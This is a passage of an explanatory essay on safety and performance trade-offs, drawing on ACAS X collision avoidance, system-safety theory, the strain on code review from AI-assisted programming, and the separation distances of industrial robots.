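The best action changes from waiting to alerting immediately when the penalty for an alert is lowered from 0.01 to 0.001. Dynamic programming finds the best policy for a given penalty, but people must choose the penalty. Lowering it moves the system along its trade-off curve, towards fewer near-collisions and more alerts.

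### A table that allows for uncertainty

The computer does all this work before the flight and stores the results in a lookup table. Aerospace America describes a table of 4.5 million states covering the last 40 seconds before a possible collision. Once a second, the equipment on board estimates the current state, looks up the penalty for each action and chooses the action with the lowest penalty.

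Estimates of the aircraft's positions and speeds are never exact. Some transponders, for instance, report altitude only to the nearest 100 feet. TCAS uses a single best estimate, whereas ACAS X keeps a range of possible states, weights each by its probability and averages the costs.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that two aircraft are 300 feet apart vertically and a 20% chance that they are 100 feet apart. Staying silent has an expected penalty of 0.002 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, or about 0.022 on average. If the penalty for an alert is 0.012 in either case, the system should alert. A system that considered only the more likely distance would stay silent. More precise sensors narrow the range of possible states, so the same method can avoid more needless alerts without ignoring unlikely dangers.

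Engineers can change a penalty or a probability and generate a new table in 10 to 15 minutes on a desktop computer. But the table is harder to inspect than a written rule, and Kochenderfer and colleagues warned that an engineer might not be able to understand it directly. Regulators would have to gain confidence in the method that produced the table, as well as in simulations and flight tests of the result, so better design does not remove the burden of assurance that Krueger emphasises.

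### Fewer near-collisions and fewer alerts

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months of work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which developed ACAS X for the FAA. The team produced nine versions of the new logic and compared each with TCAS.

To measure safety, they simulated millions of encounters, using a statistical model built from nine months of US radar recordings. They tested both systems on the same encounters, with the same models of sensor errors and pilot responses. A near-collision meant two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The main measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

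| Contribution to the risk ratio | TCAS | ACAS X | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved near-collisions | 1.90% | 0.67% | 66% |
| Induced near-collisions | 1.62% | 0.81% | 50% |
| Total, as reported | 3.60% | 1.48% | 59% |

For every 10,000 near-collisions that would happen without a warning system, there would be 360 with TCAS and 148 with ACAS X.

To measure disruption, the team simulated both systems on more than 100,000 encounters recorded around busy US airports. ACAS X issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts, meaning those that required a climb or descent. The paper gives the reduction in all alerts as 59% in the abstract and the summary of results, but as 50% in the main discussion. ACAS X also issued 53% fewer alerts that told pilots to cross the other aircraft's altitude, an instruction they are often reluctant to follow.

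In one encounter, an aircraft was descending while another climbed towards it and then levelled off. TCAS instructed the descending crew to continue down through the other aircraft's altitude, then to climb, and finally to level off. ACAS X waited slightly longer and issued a single instruction to level off, which the pilots already intended to do.

### Why both measures improved

Holland and colleagues gave both systems the same sensor information, so the gains came from ACAS X making better use of it. TCAS's designers had used straight-line predictions with wide margins to guard against unexpected movements. ACAS X weighs possible movements by their probability, so it can ignore many aircraft that are close but unlikely to collide, and still respond to less obvious dangers. It can also wait when a few more seconds of information are worth more than an early warning.

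Safety and performance also overlapped. Nearly two-fifths of the fall in the risk ratio came from avoiding near-collisions that the warning system itself would have caused. Some of that improvement probably came from better instructions as well as fewer of them. But most of the fall came from preventing more of the near-collisions that would have happened without the system, so the benefits went well beyond avoiding needless interference.

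ACAS X resembles detector B in the warehouse example, rather than a new setting of detector A. People who think safety must reduce performance can fairly reply that TCAS was below the trade-off curve and that ACAS X only removed waste. But specialists had refined TCAS for decades without removing this waste, so engineers who assume that an established system has reached its limit may miss large gains.

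### The trade-offs that remained

The first versions of ACAS X still involved trade-offs, despite the new method. All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS in simulation, but the first three issued more disruptive alerts. The first also reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict.

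The team had required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure, so it kept adjusting the penalties. It raised the general penalty for an alert and added another that grew with the change in vertical speed the alert required. It also raised the penalty for a first reversal and ruled out further reversals by making their penalty infinite. In the final version, reversals were about two-thirds less common than with TCAS.

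ACAS X still did worse than TCAS on one measure. It was 6% more likely to strengthen an alert, for example by telling pilots to climb faster, because it tended to start with the mildest instruction that seemed safe.

Holland and colleagues give detailed safety figures only for the last version, so it is unclear whether reducing disruption made the system less safe than earlier versions. Their results show that ACAS X began with a large enough safety advantage over TCAS for designers to improve its other qualities and still keep it safer.

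### The European validation

A later test by EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic agency, also found gains on both measures, but a smaller improvement in safety. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared TCAS with ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, using simulated encounters based on European radar data and equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours.

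When all pilots followed their instructions, ACAS Xa improved safety by 16 to 24%, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions. The improvement was about 47% when one pilot did not comply. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories.

ACAS Xa was less safe than TCAS in one altitude band, between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. Both systems were very effective there, and the difference was about a tenth the size of ACAS Xa's overall advantage. ACAS Xa issued advisories in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. In the encounters where it issued none, the aircraft were converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety from the lack of an advisory. EUROCONTROL judged ACAS Xa acceptable for use in Europe.

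The safety gain is much smaller than the 59% that Holland and colleagues reported, although the reduction in alerts is similar. The designers may have given up some safety for fewer alerts in later versions, but the studies also used different software and models of air traffic, so the figures are not enough to tell whether they did. FAA studies of ACAS Xa had results close to the European ones, with a 20% improvement in safety and 65% fewer alerts. These later figures are a better guide to what airlines could expect.

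### Pilots in the simulations

All these comparisons concern a technical system in the sense defined earlier, because the pilots are simulated. The standard model assumes they follow each instruction after a fixed delay. EUROCONTROL also tested simulated pilots who ignored their instructions, which is a useful check, but real crews may respond late, misunderstand an alert or follow a controller instead.

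The choice of model can change the alerting logic. In a simplified problem, Kochenderfer and colleagues assumed that pilots always took five seconds to respond. The resulting optimal logic gave no alert in some situations just before a collision, because the pilots could not react in time and the alert would still incur a penalty. If the model had allowed for an occasional quick response, an alert might have been worthwhile.

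According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015), the FAA flight-tested a prototype in more than 120 encounter scenarios in 2013. Such tests can show that the equipment works in the air, but they are far too few to measure differences in collision risk, and they cannot show whether pilots would trust the system more after years with fewer needless alerts. EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service, partly because future traffic might contain risks that its simulations had missed.

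### An improvement that airlines have not adopted

In 2015 MIT Lincoln Laboratory expected more than 30,000 airliners and cargo aircraft to eventually carry ACAS Xa. By January 2026 none had an operational system, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a collision in Washington a year earlier.

A standards body completed the technical requirements in 2018, but European regulators did not recognise them until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify for European airspace. No US rule requires airlines to switch, and manufacturers can keep producing existing TCAS models indefinitely. Passengers have therefore not yet benefited from the reported gains in safety and efficiency.

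On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an army helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard. The airliner carried TCAS, which gave its crew a traffic advisory about 19 seconds before the collision. It issued no instruction to climb or descend, because TCAS suppresses those instructions below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending.

Designers had set this cutoff to prevent needless alerts near the ground, partly because aircraft waiting to take off could trigger alerts in those about to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had used this to lower the cutoff. Needless alerts had therefore reduced safety indirectly, because designers had switched off part of the protection to avoid them.

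Installing ACAS Xa in its current form would not have solved the problem, because it has the same cutoff. The NTSB found that it would have given the airliner's crew a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier, but no instruction to climb or descend.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran further simulations of the accident for the investigation. Allowing ACAS Xa to issue instructions down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%, compared with TCAS and its existing cutoff. But making the same change to TCAS reduced the risk by more than 65%, so much of the benefit came from the lower cutoff rather than the new logic. The simulations assumed that pilots would follow the instructions within five seconds and covered only variations of this encounter.

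The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that are currently required to carry TCAS. It also asked the FAA to study whether it could safely lower the cutoff. Lowering it might bring back some needless alerts near the ground.

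## The view that people and organisations decide the outcome

ACAS Xa did better than TCAS in most simulations, but it cannot prevent collisions while airlines fly without it. Some safety researchers consider this normal. They argue that safety depends on the machine, its users and institutions together, and that people under pressure tend to work a safer machine harder, which uses up some of the added safety.

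### Why a component's score cannot settle the matter

The argument comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from interactions between a system's parts. Its researchers call safety an emergent property, meaning that nobody can assess it by examining one part alone. In the 2002 collision over Germany, for example, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance units (TCAS) gave compatible instructions, but one crew followed an air traffic controller instead. Caution can also cause problems. During a San Francisco blackout, driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets.

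In the 2022 chapter on system safety, Dobbe writes that a controller, whether a person or a machine, needs goals that include the safety limits, the power to act, feedback about what is happening, and an adequate model of the process it controls. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when these are missing. Officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, with the help of a risk classification system. The system relied on illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards and did not account for how a false accusation affects a family. A more accurate classifier would have flagged fewer innocent families, but it would not have protected those it still flagged.

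Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies the same reasoning to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which 96 experts defined an AI system's safety as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this definition describes a model's reliability, which the gas tank example showed is different from safety. Weather forecasts, for instance, are often wrong, but flying remains safe because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

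Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, which goes too far. If trained crews and live measurements can make an unreliable forecast safe to use, the right people and checks might do the same for an unreliable general-purpose model in a narrow job. The argument better supports Dobbe's more modest advice to consider simpler models where lives are at stake.

Kroll and colleagues also list ways organisations go wrong. One is constant haste. The US Navy has never lost a submarine certified under its hull-assurance programme. The USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had no certificate because the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner, though investigators never settled why it sank. Another is hostility to bad news. When a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, its risk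 staff changed the assumptions in their model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

Organisations also push responsibility onto whoever is closest to the machine. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the test driver had been looking at a phone. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, point out that managers could review how their drivers behaved but rarely did. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors, as Dobbe's earlier chapter reports, but Raji and Dobbe wrongly describe Uber's poor safety culture as the official cause.

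Investigators can find an organisational failing behind almost any accident once they know how it ended. The view is therefore more useful when it predicts how people will respond to pressure or to a better machine. Erik Hollnagel, Jens Rasmussen and David Woods made such predictions long before the current generation of AI.

### Efficiency and thoroughness

Hollnagel's book *The ETTO Principle* (2009) describes the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, which people make because they rarely have enough time to prepare and check everything they do. They are more thorough when safety or quality seems most important, and quicker when output does. They cannot maximise both efficiency and thoroughness, and a job fails if it gets too little of either.

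In a hypothetical example, a pharmacist takes four minutes to check a prescription fully against the patient's records and half a minute to glance at the drug and dose. If 300 prescriptions arrive in an eight-hour shift, the pharmacist can fully check at most 94 and must glance at the other 206. An experienced pharmacist will choose the 94 that look unusual. This usually works because most ordinary-looking prescriptions are harmless, but occasionally one of them contains a dangerous combination and a patient is harmed.

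The pharmacist did nothing different on the day of the accident. Hollnagel argues that the same shortcuts produce successes and failures, so a manager who bans glancing will also stop most patients from getting their medicine on time. Some shortcuts involve other people. The pharmacist may assume the doctor has already checked for bad drug combinations, while the doctor assumes the pharmacist will.

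Hollnagel says that machines make this trade-off only if someone designs it into them. A barcode scanner checks the three-hundredth packet exactly as it checked the first, however long the queue. Hollnagel's point is perhaps the clearest statement of how technical and socio-technical systems differ. Engineers can test the scanner on a quiet afternoon and learn how it will behave in a rush, but the same test would mislead them about the pharmacist.

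### Machines that learn when to stop

Hollnagel's distinction is less clear for a machine that learns how much effort to make. In 2016 the computer scientist Alex Graves trained neural networks to decide for themselves how many steps of computation to spend on each input, with a penalty for every extra step. Developers can train language models in a similar way. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning uses more computing. A simple training reward would be

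R = K − λn

where K is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of reasoning steps, and λ is the price of a step. The formula resembles the one that penalises alerts in ACAS X. If λ is 0.01, another step is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than one percentage point.

A model trained like this will skip a check that would catch one error in 1,000, even if that error could kill someone, because the reward is the same for all wrong answers. If the developer made the dangerous error count 100 times as much, the expected benefit of the check would be ten times the reward lost by running it. Like the pharmacist, the model saves effort where care rarely helps. It is usually right, but skipping checks to be fast also causes some of its errors.

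Hollnagel's claim holds only if "designed in" includes whatever training produces. The developer chose the penalty for each step, but nobody specified which questions should get less care. An engineer cannot tell from the design which questions those are and has to find out by testing, as with a person.

The pharmacist hurries more as the queue grows, but the queue does not directly affect a trained model. It does affect the model's owner, who may respond by choosing a cheaper setting that allows less reasoning. Commercial pressure can therefore change how carefully the model works without any change to its training, and tests on the more expensive setting would no longer apply.

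### Drift towards the edge of safe operation

Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described in 1997 how small adjustments like the pharmacist's add up across an organisation. He pictured all the ways a team could do its work as an area with three edges. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second overloads the staff, and crossing the third leads to accidents. Managers who watch costs push the team away from bankruptcy, and staff who look for easier ways of working move it away from overload. Unless something pushes back, the team drifts towards the edge where accidents happen.

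People can tell when they are approaching two of these edges, because they see the accounts every month and feel the workload every day, but they often cannot see the edge of safe operation until they cross it.

Backup protections can make a growing risk even harder to see. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards and each fails one time in 100, so all three fail together one time in a million. If the staff responsible for each safeguard save money on maintenance until it fails one time in 10, all three fail together one time in 1,000. The risk has grown a thousandfold, although no one saw anything go wrong and each saving looked harmless. Rasmussen wrote that defences tend to decay in this way "when pressure toward cost-effectiveness is dominating".

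Kroll and colleagues give the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as an extreme case. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in colder weather than the rockets' design allowed for, but NASA and its contractor had become used to accepting degraded conditions that had caused no visible harm. Rasmussen concluded that such drift is predictable but not inevitable. Dobbe stresses its predictability, which means that organisations can watch for it and correct it.

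### How extra output uses up an improvement

Woods, an American researcher who studies how people work with machines, proposed the law of stretched systems. According to this law, organisations run their systems close to capacity, so when an improvement creates slack, they soon use it to do more work or work faster. If that is right, a safer machine may not lead to fewer accidents.

The expected number of accidents is the number of operations multiplied by the risk of each one. Suppose a port buys a crane that halves the risk of a serious accident on each lift.

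| Situation | Lifts a year | Risk per lift | Expected accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old crane | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| New crane, same work | 1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 5 |
| New crane, twice the work | 2,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 10 |
| New crane, twice the work in a hurry | 2,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |

When the port doubles its work, the expected number of accidents returns to 10. Each lift is twice as safe as it was, but as many workers get hurt as before. If the port also hurries, so that the risk per lift returns to its old level, the expected number of accidents doubles to 20.

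The number of accidents at one port also leaves out what the extra million containers replaced. If they would otherwise have passed through another port with an old crane, the two ports together would have had 20 accidents and now have 10. If they represent new trade, the number of accidents stays the same, though people get twice as many goods. Anyone who claims that safety and performance coincide should therefore say whether they are counting accidents per operation or in total, and what the extra operations replaced.

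Dobbe describes a similar effect in computing, where more efficient AI models may increase total energy use because cheaper models attract more users. But organisations do not always use up the whole improvement. Airlines carry many times more passengers than in the early 1970s, yet far fewer people die in airline crashes each year, because the risk per flight fell faster than traffic grew. Woods's law therefore describes a pressure whose strength has to be measured in each case.

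### A company that doubled its code changes

AI-assisted programming is a good test because companies keep detailed records of how they write software. Developers submit changes in packages called pull requests, which a colleague usually reviews before anyone merges them into the shared code. Developers can revert (undo) a merged change if it causes trouble.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged changes within a year by using AI. Merged changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

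AI may not account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase affected all developers at the same time, so they could not tell how much of it AI caused.

The number of changes across the company more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

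| Share of changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. If the review figures cover the same period, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 of the 100 to about 99 of the 310. Much as Hollnagel would expect, the typical remaining reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

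Yet developers did not have to revert a larger share of changes, and across the company that share fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. By the company's own measures, output had doubled without a loss of quality.

Efficiency also depends on cost. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on the main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856, and spending per change rose more than tenfold. The monthly spending is still small compared with a developer's salary, but the study did not measure the value of the extra code, so it cannot show how much efficiency the company gained.

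### What reverts leave out

The number of failures rose because the company made more changes and the same share of them failed. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, and the company had more developers by the end. Customers are affected by the number of failures, not the proportion of changes that fail, just as the port's workers are affected by the number of accidents.

Revert counts also include only problems that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing a change. Developers often fix a fault by writing another change instead. The number of bug-fixing changes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. He and colleagues could not tell whether the bug fixes addressed old faults or new ones that AI had introduced, though they found no sign that AI-written changes were especially likely to be followed by fixes. Neither count includes undiscovered security holes or code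 that works today but will be hard to understand in two years. Revert counts also don't measure severity, since a misplaced button and a day-long outage each count once.

The revert rate may have stayed flat because AI reviewers catch faults as well as people did, in which case the company gained speed without losing quality. Or the company may have weakened one of its defences while automated tests and other checks still hide the effect, as in Rasmussen's model. The revert rate would be the same in both cases until a serious fault got through. The company could distinguish them by planting known faults in some changes before review and counting how many AI and human reviewers each catch.

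Even a complete record of faults would be an imperfect measure of safety, because faults in customer-support software seldom injure anyone. The study is better evidence of how an organisation responds when one part of its work speeds up.

### Speed and stability across the industry

Human review has become less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. For other changes the figure was 46%, although people still reviewed about 80% of them. Some of these other changes probably involved undetected AI use, but the fall also suggests that reviewers with more to read spend less time on all code, including what people wrote themselves.

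*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. For changes written with AI, contributors with little previous involvement in the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. The reverse was true for changes written without AI.

The best-known evidence on speed and stability comes from DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys software teams. Its 2024 report linked a 25% increase in AI adoption to a 1.5% fall in the rate of delivery and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to TechTarget. Google's *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025) found that AI adoption was now associated with faster delivery, but still with less stable delivery. Google Cloud (2025) explained that more changes lead to instability when teams lack strong automated testing and fast feedback.

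This result may differ from the flat revert rate that He and colleagues found because the two measure different things. DORA asks teams how often a release needs urgent repair and how often they must make unplanned releases after an incident, so it can pick up faults that developers fix without reverting anything. It also covers many kinds of organisation, whereas He and colleagues chose a company with unusually favourable conditions, including unlimited spending on AI tools. Neither source is conclusive. DORA relies on self-reports and cannot show that AI caused the instability.

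More recent evidence is mixed. According to the podcast *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), a May 2026 DORA report on the financial return from AI describes productivity dipping for one to three months before output rises. In October, *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reported on more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from the testing company CircleCI. Main versions of software had been failing these tests more often than at any time in five years, but success rates had since recovered and teams were repairing failures sooner. Most teams were still not delivering faster, because unfinished work was piling up.

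That recovery is evidence against the simple prediction that faster programming must keep making software less stable. It also suggests that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to checking and combining it, so much of the gain in the technical system does not reach users.

### Keeping part of the gain

More automation may not remove this limit. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that AI review eliminates the problem of too many changes to review. Its interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they are already overloaded. AI review also creates work, since 89% of the developers surveyed checked whether its comments were valid.

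Organisations can instead strengthen their other defences as output grows. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo faulty releases. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Tyson Singer, who runs technology at the company, blames the strain on quality on the pace of change rather than on bad AI-written code. Singer has reason to defend Spotify's use of AI, but the explanation fits Woods's law.

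A stricter method is to decide in advance how much failure is acceptable. Kroll and colleagues describe the error budget, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has failed for that long, engineers delay new features until it is reliable again. The budget shows managers where Rasmussen's invisible edge is and stops them from using every improvement to increase output.

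Kroll and colleagues think the error budget needs leaders to commit to it before they know which launch it will delay. Leaders can usually still override it, though by custom an override has serious consequences and leads to a formal review. An error budget also allows some failure, which is easier to justify for a website than for a machine that can kill. And it works only if people can count the failures. A company knows within minutes that its website is down, but it may not learn for years that its reviewers have stopped noticing a certain kind of fault.

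## How better sensing shrinks the safety margin of industrial robots

When people work beside robot arms, engineers calculate the safety margin between them by adding up several distances. Some are needed only because sensors are slow or imprecise, and others because a heavy arm takes time to stop. Engineers can therefore work out how much of the efficiency lost to the margin comes from poor sensing and how much from the arm's stopping time.

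### How a robot keeps its distance

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how far a person is from a robot, and the robot slows or stops as the person approaches. It must stop before the two can touch. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement as three zones. The robot runs at full speed while people stay in the outer zone, slows when someone enters the middle one and stops when someone enters the inner one. A large inner zone takes up floor space, and everyone who walks through it interrupts the job.

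ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, explained how to calculate the separation distance. ISO (2025), the international standards body, has since moved most of that specification into ISO 10218-2, its current standard for installing industrial robots. Anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow its annex on separation distance. The 2011 edition listed the method but gave no technical details, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The new edition also requires suppliers to tell users how quickly each safety function responds, which users need to check the calculation.

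ISO 10218-2 avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be suitable for working beside people. The same arm may be harmless when moving boxes of tissues and dangerous when moving hot metal bolts.

### Six distances added together

The protective distance is

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, the specification's default walking speed, while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop once it starts braking. The table compares a slow sensing system, which reacts in 0.4 seconds, with a fast one, which reacts in 0.1 seconds.

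| Term | What it allows for | Slow system | Fast system |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.12 m | 0.64 m |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.40 m | 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
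| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| S | Total | 2.09 m | 1.16 m |

S_h is the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the reaction and stopping times, so it is 1.6 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 1.12 m for the slow system. S_r is the robot's speed multiplied by the reaction time alone.

The fast system's safety margin is 0.93 m smaller. Its greater precision accounts for only 0.15 m of this reduction, and its shorter reaction time accounts for the rest. Each tenth of a second of delay adds 0.26 m to the margin, because the person covers 0.16 m in that time and the robot covers 0.10 m.

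Finer sensors can also reduce C. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the rule C = 8(d − 14) for a light curtain, a row of beams that detects objects crossing it. Both C and d are in millimetres, and d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects as small as 39 mm needs an allowance of 0.20 m, as in the table, while one that detects objects as small as 14 mm needs none.

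Even a system with no delay and no measurement error would need a margin of 0.63 m, because during the 0.3 seconds of braking the robot would travel 0.15 m and the person 0.48 m. Delay and uncertainty therefore account for about 70% of the slow system's margin, and braking for the other 30%. No real system could recover the whole 70%, because the controller needs time to work and the brakes need time to engage. The 0.63 m limit is specific to this arm at this speed and, unlike Bode's integral, would change if engineers fitted a lighter arm or stronger brakes.

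The two margins are designed to give equal protection, so moving the line from 2.09 m to 1.16 m improves efficiency without changing safety. To improve both, the factory must keep some of the gain as extra distance. For example, a line at 1.5 m would free 0.59 m of floor and leave 0.34 m to spare. The factory could also leave the line at 2.09 m and run the arm at about 1.9 m/s, if the arm brakes just as hard from the higher speed. Woods's law suggests that a busy factory will often choose the higher speed.

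### Tracking people more closely

Measuring the operator's distance from the robot's nearest moving part, instead of from its base, shrinks the margin further. In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) did this by tracking the robot's arm and using a depth camera and software to locate the operator's head, arms and torso, with a small allowance for the size of each body part. Their robot needed a protective distance of 1.17 m. If the system had measured only from the base, it would have had to add the arm's full reach of 0.8 m, for a total of 1.97 m.

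The tests also included settings that let the robot touch people gently. The specification permits contact if the force is low enough, except with the head. The fastest collaborative setting slowed the arm to 0.42 m/s when any tracked body part came near, and stopped it only when the operator's head came within 0.60 m. Part of the apparent physical limit had therefore come from the rule against touching a moving robot.

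No factory could have relied on that camera in 2019, because it was not certified for safety use. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports that certified systems for tracking people have since come on the market. The paper's experiment also shows that a controller might gain from knowing more about a person's movement. The standard method assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot at a constant speed, while the paper's controller used the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and robot during an emergency stop.

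In a 15,000-second simulation using recorded human movements, the arm completed 41 laps of its task under the standard method and 789 under the new one. The gain came partly from better prediction and partly from the new controller's ability to swerve off its path to avoid the person. The new controller missed about 7% of the points it was supposed to reach, while the standard method missed none.

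The arm also kept less distance from people than these figures suggest. In a test on a real robot, a person moved quickly towards the arm, and the distance fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person. Parma and colleagues claim a mathematical guarantee of safety, but it depends on correctly predicting the person's acceleration. They suggest a larger margin to cover prediction errors, which would lose some of the gain in speed.

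### Learning which task to do next

A robot can also lose less time to the safety margin by staying out of people's way. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* with an arm that packed small items into four boxes. An operator moved among three work areas, packing, inspecting and refilling. The arm slowed in steps as the operator came within 1.6 m, 1.2 m, 0.8 m and 0.6 m.

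They first let the robot choose boxes at random for about 90 minutes and recorded how much it slowed. They then trained a neural network to predict the average slowdown over the next 14 seconds for each box the robot might fill. After that, the robot chose the box with the smallest predicted slowdown.

| How the robot chose a box | Average task time, any box available | Average task time, full boxes unavailable |
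|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.7 s | 24.9 s |
| In a fixed order | 26.8 s | 27.1 s |
| Farthest from the operator now | 24.5 s | 25.1 s |
| Smallest predicted slowdown | 18.6 s | 20.2 s |

Learning cut task time by about 25% in one version of the task and 19% in the other, compared with choosing boxes at random. Choosing the box farthest from the operator hardly helped, because the operator had often moved by the time the arm arrived.

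The network did not control the safety function. If it predicted badly, the arm slowed down more often, but it still slowed whenever the operator came close. The robot lost less time with the same protective distance, which suggests that the old schedule was wasteful.

The experiment was small, with 60 to 80 choices per method in one version and 180 in the other. The operator had to press a button at the start of each new job so the system knew where they were heading, and Faroni and colleagues expect the method to work best when people repeat similar tasks. They did not compare it with a planner that knew the true safety settings. Such a planner might do better, but engineers often cannot get those settings. In a companion paper, *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the same team explains that many real cells use fixed zones or detect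 whether anyone is present, instead of using the specification's continuous calculation.

*Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (Sandrini, Faroni and Pedrocchi, 2025) uses a related method to decide which tasks a person and a robot should do at the same time. The method shortened the whole process by up to 18% and increased the average distance between the person and the robot. Here safety and performance come closer to coinciding, although average distance is a weak measure of safety because injuries happen at the smallest distances.

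### Fitting the zone to where people stand

In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing the size of the protective zone. They mounted a camera in robot cells in use at two companies and recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. Software distinguished people working at the cell from those just passing by.

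The engineers then replayed the recorded movements against several possible zones and counted how often each would have stopped the robot. Fewer passers-by enter a smaller zone, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder. In the example with the slow sensing system, shrinking the zone from 2.09 m to 1.75 m would mean slowing the arm from 1.0 to 0.7 m/s. A movement that took 10 seconds would then take about 14, so the smaller zone would save time only if it reduced stopping by more than 4 seconds per movement.

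In one cell, the method recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. Bajrami and colleagues did not publish cycle times, and confidentiality agreements prevented them from releasing the full data. Because the average comes from only two cells, it is an indication of what is possible, and gains elsewhere could easily differ.

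Other companies were reluctant to try the system. Changing a zone that inspectors have approved means repeating the risk assessment, and some companies worried about filming their staff. In a survey of German robot installers that Bajrami and colleagues cite, only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a working cell with such data. The researchers recommend choosing the zone before a cell opens, so that no approved design has to change. But people's use of a cell can't be recorded before it opens, and data from an existing cell may not apply to a new one, since the two cells they studied had noticeably different traffic.

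### When someone behaves unusually

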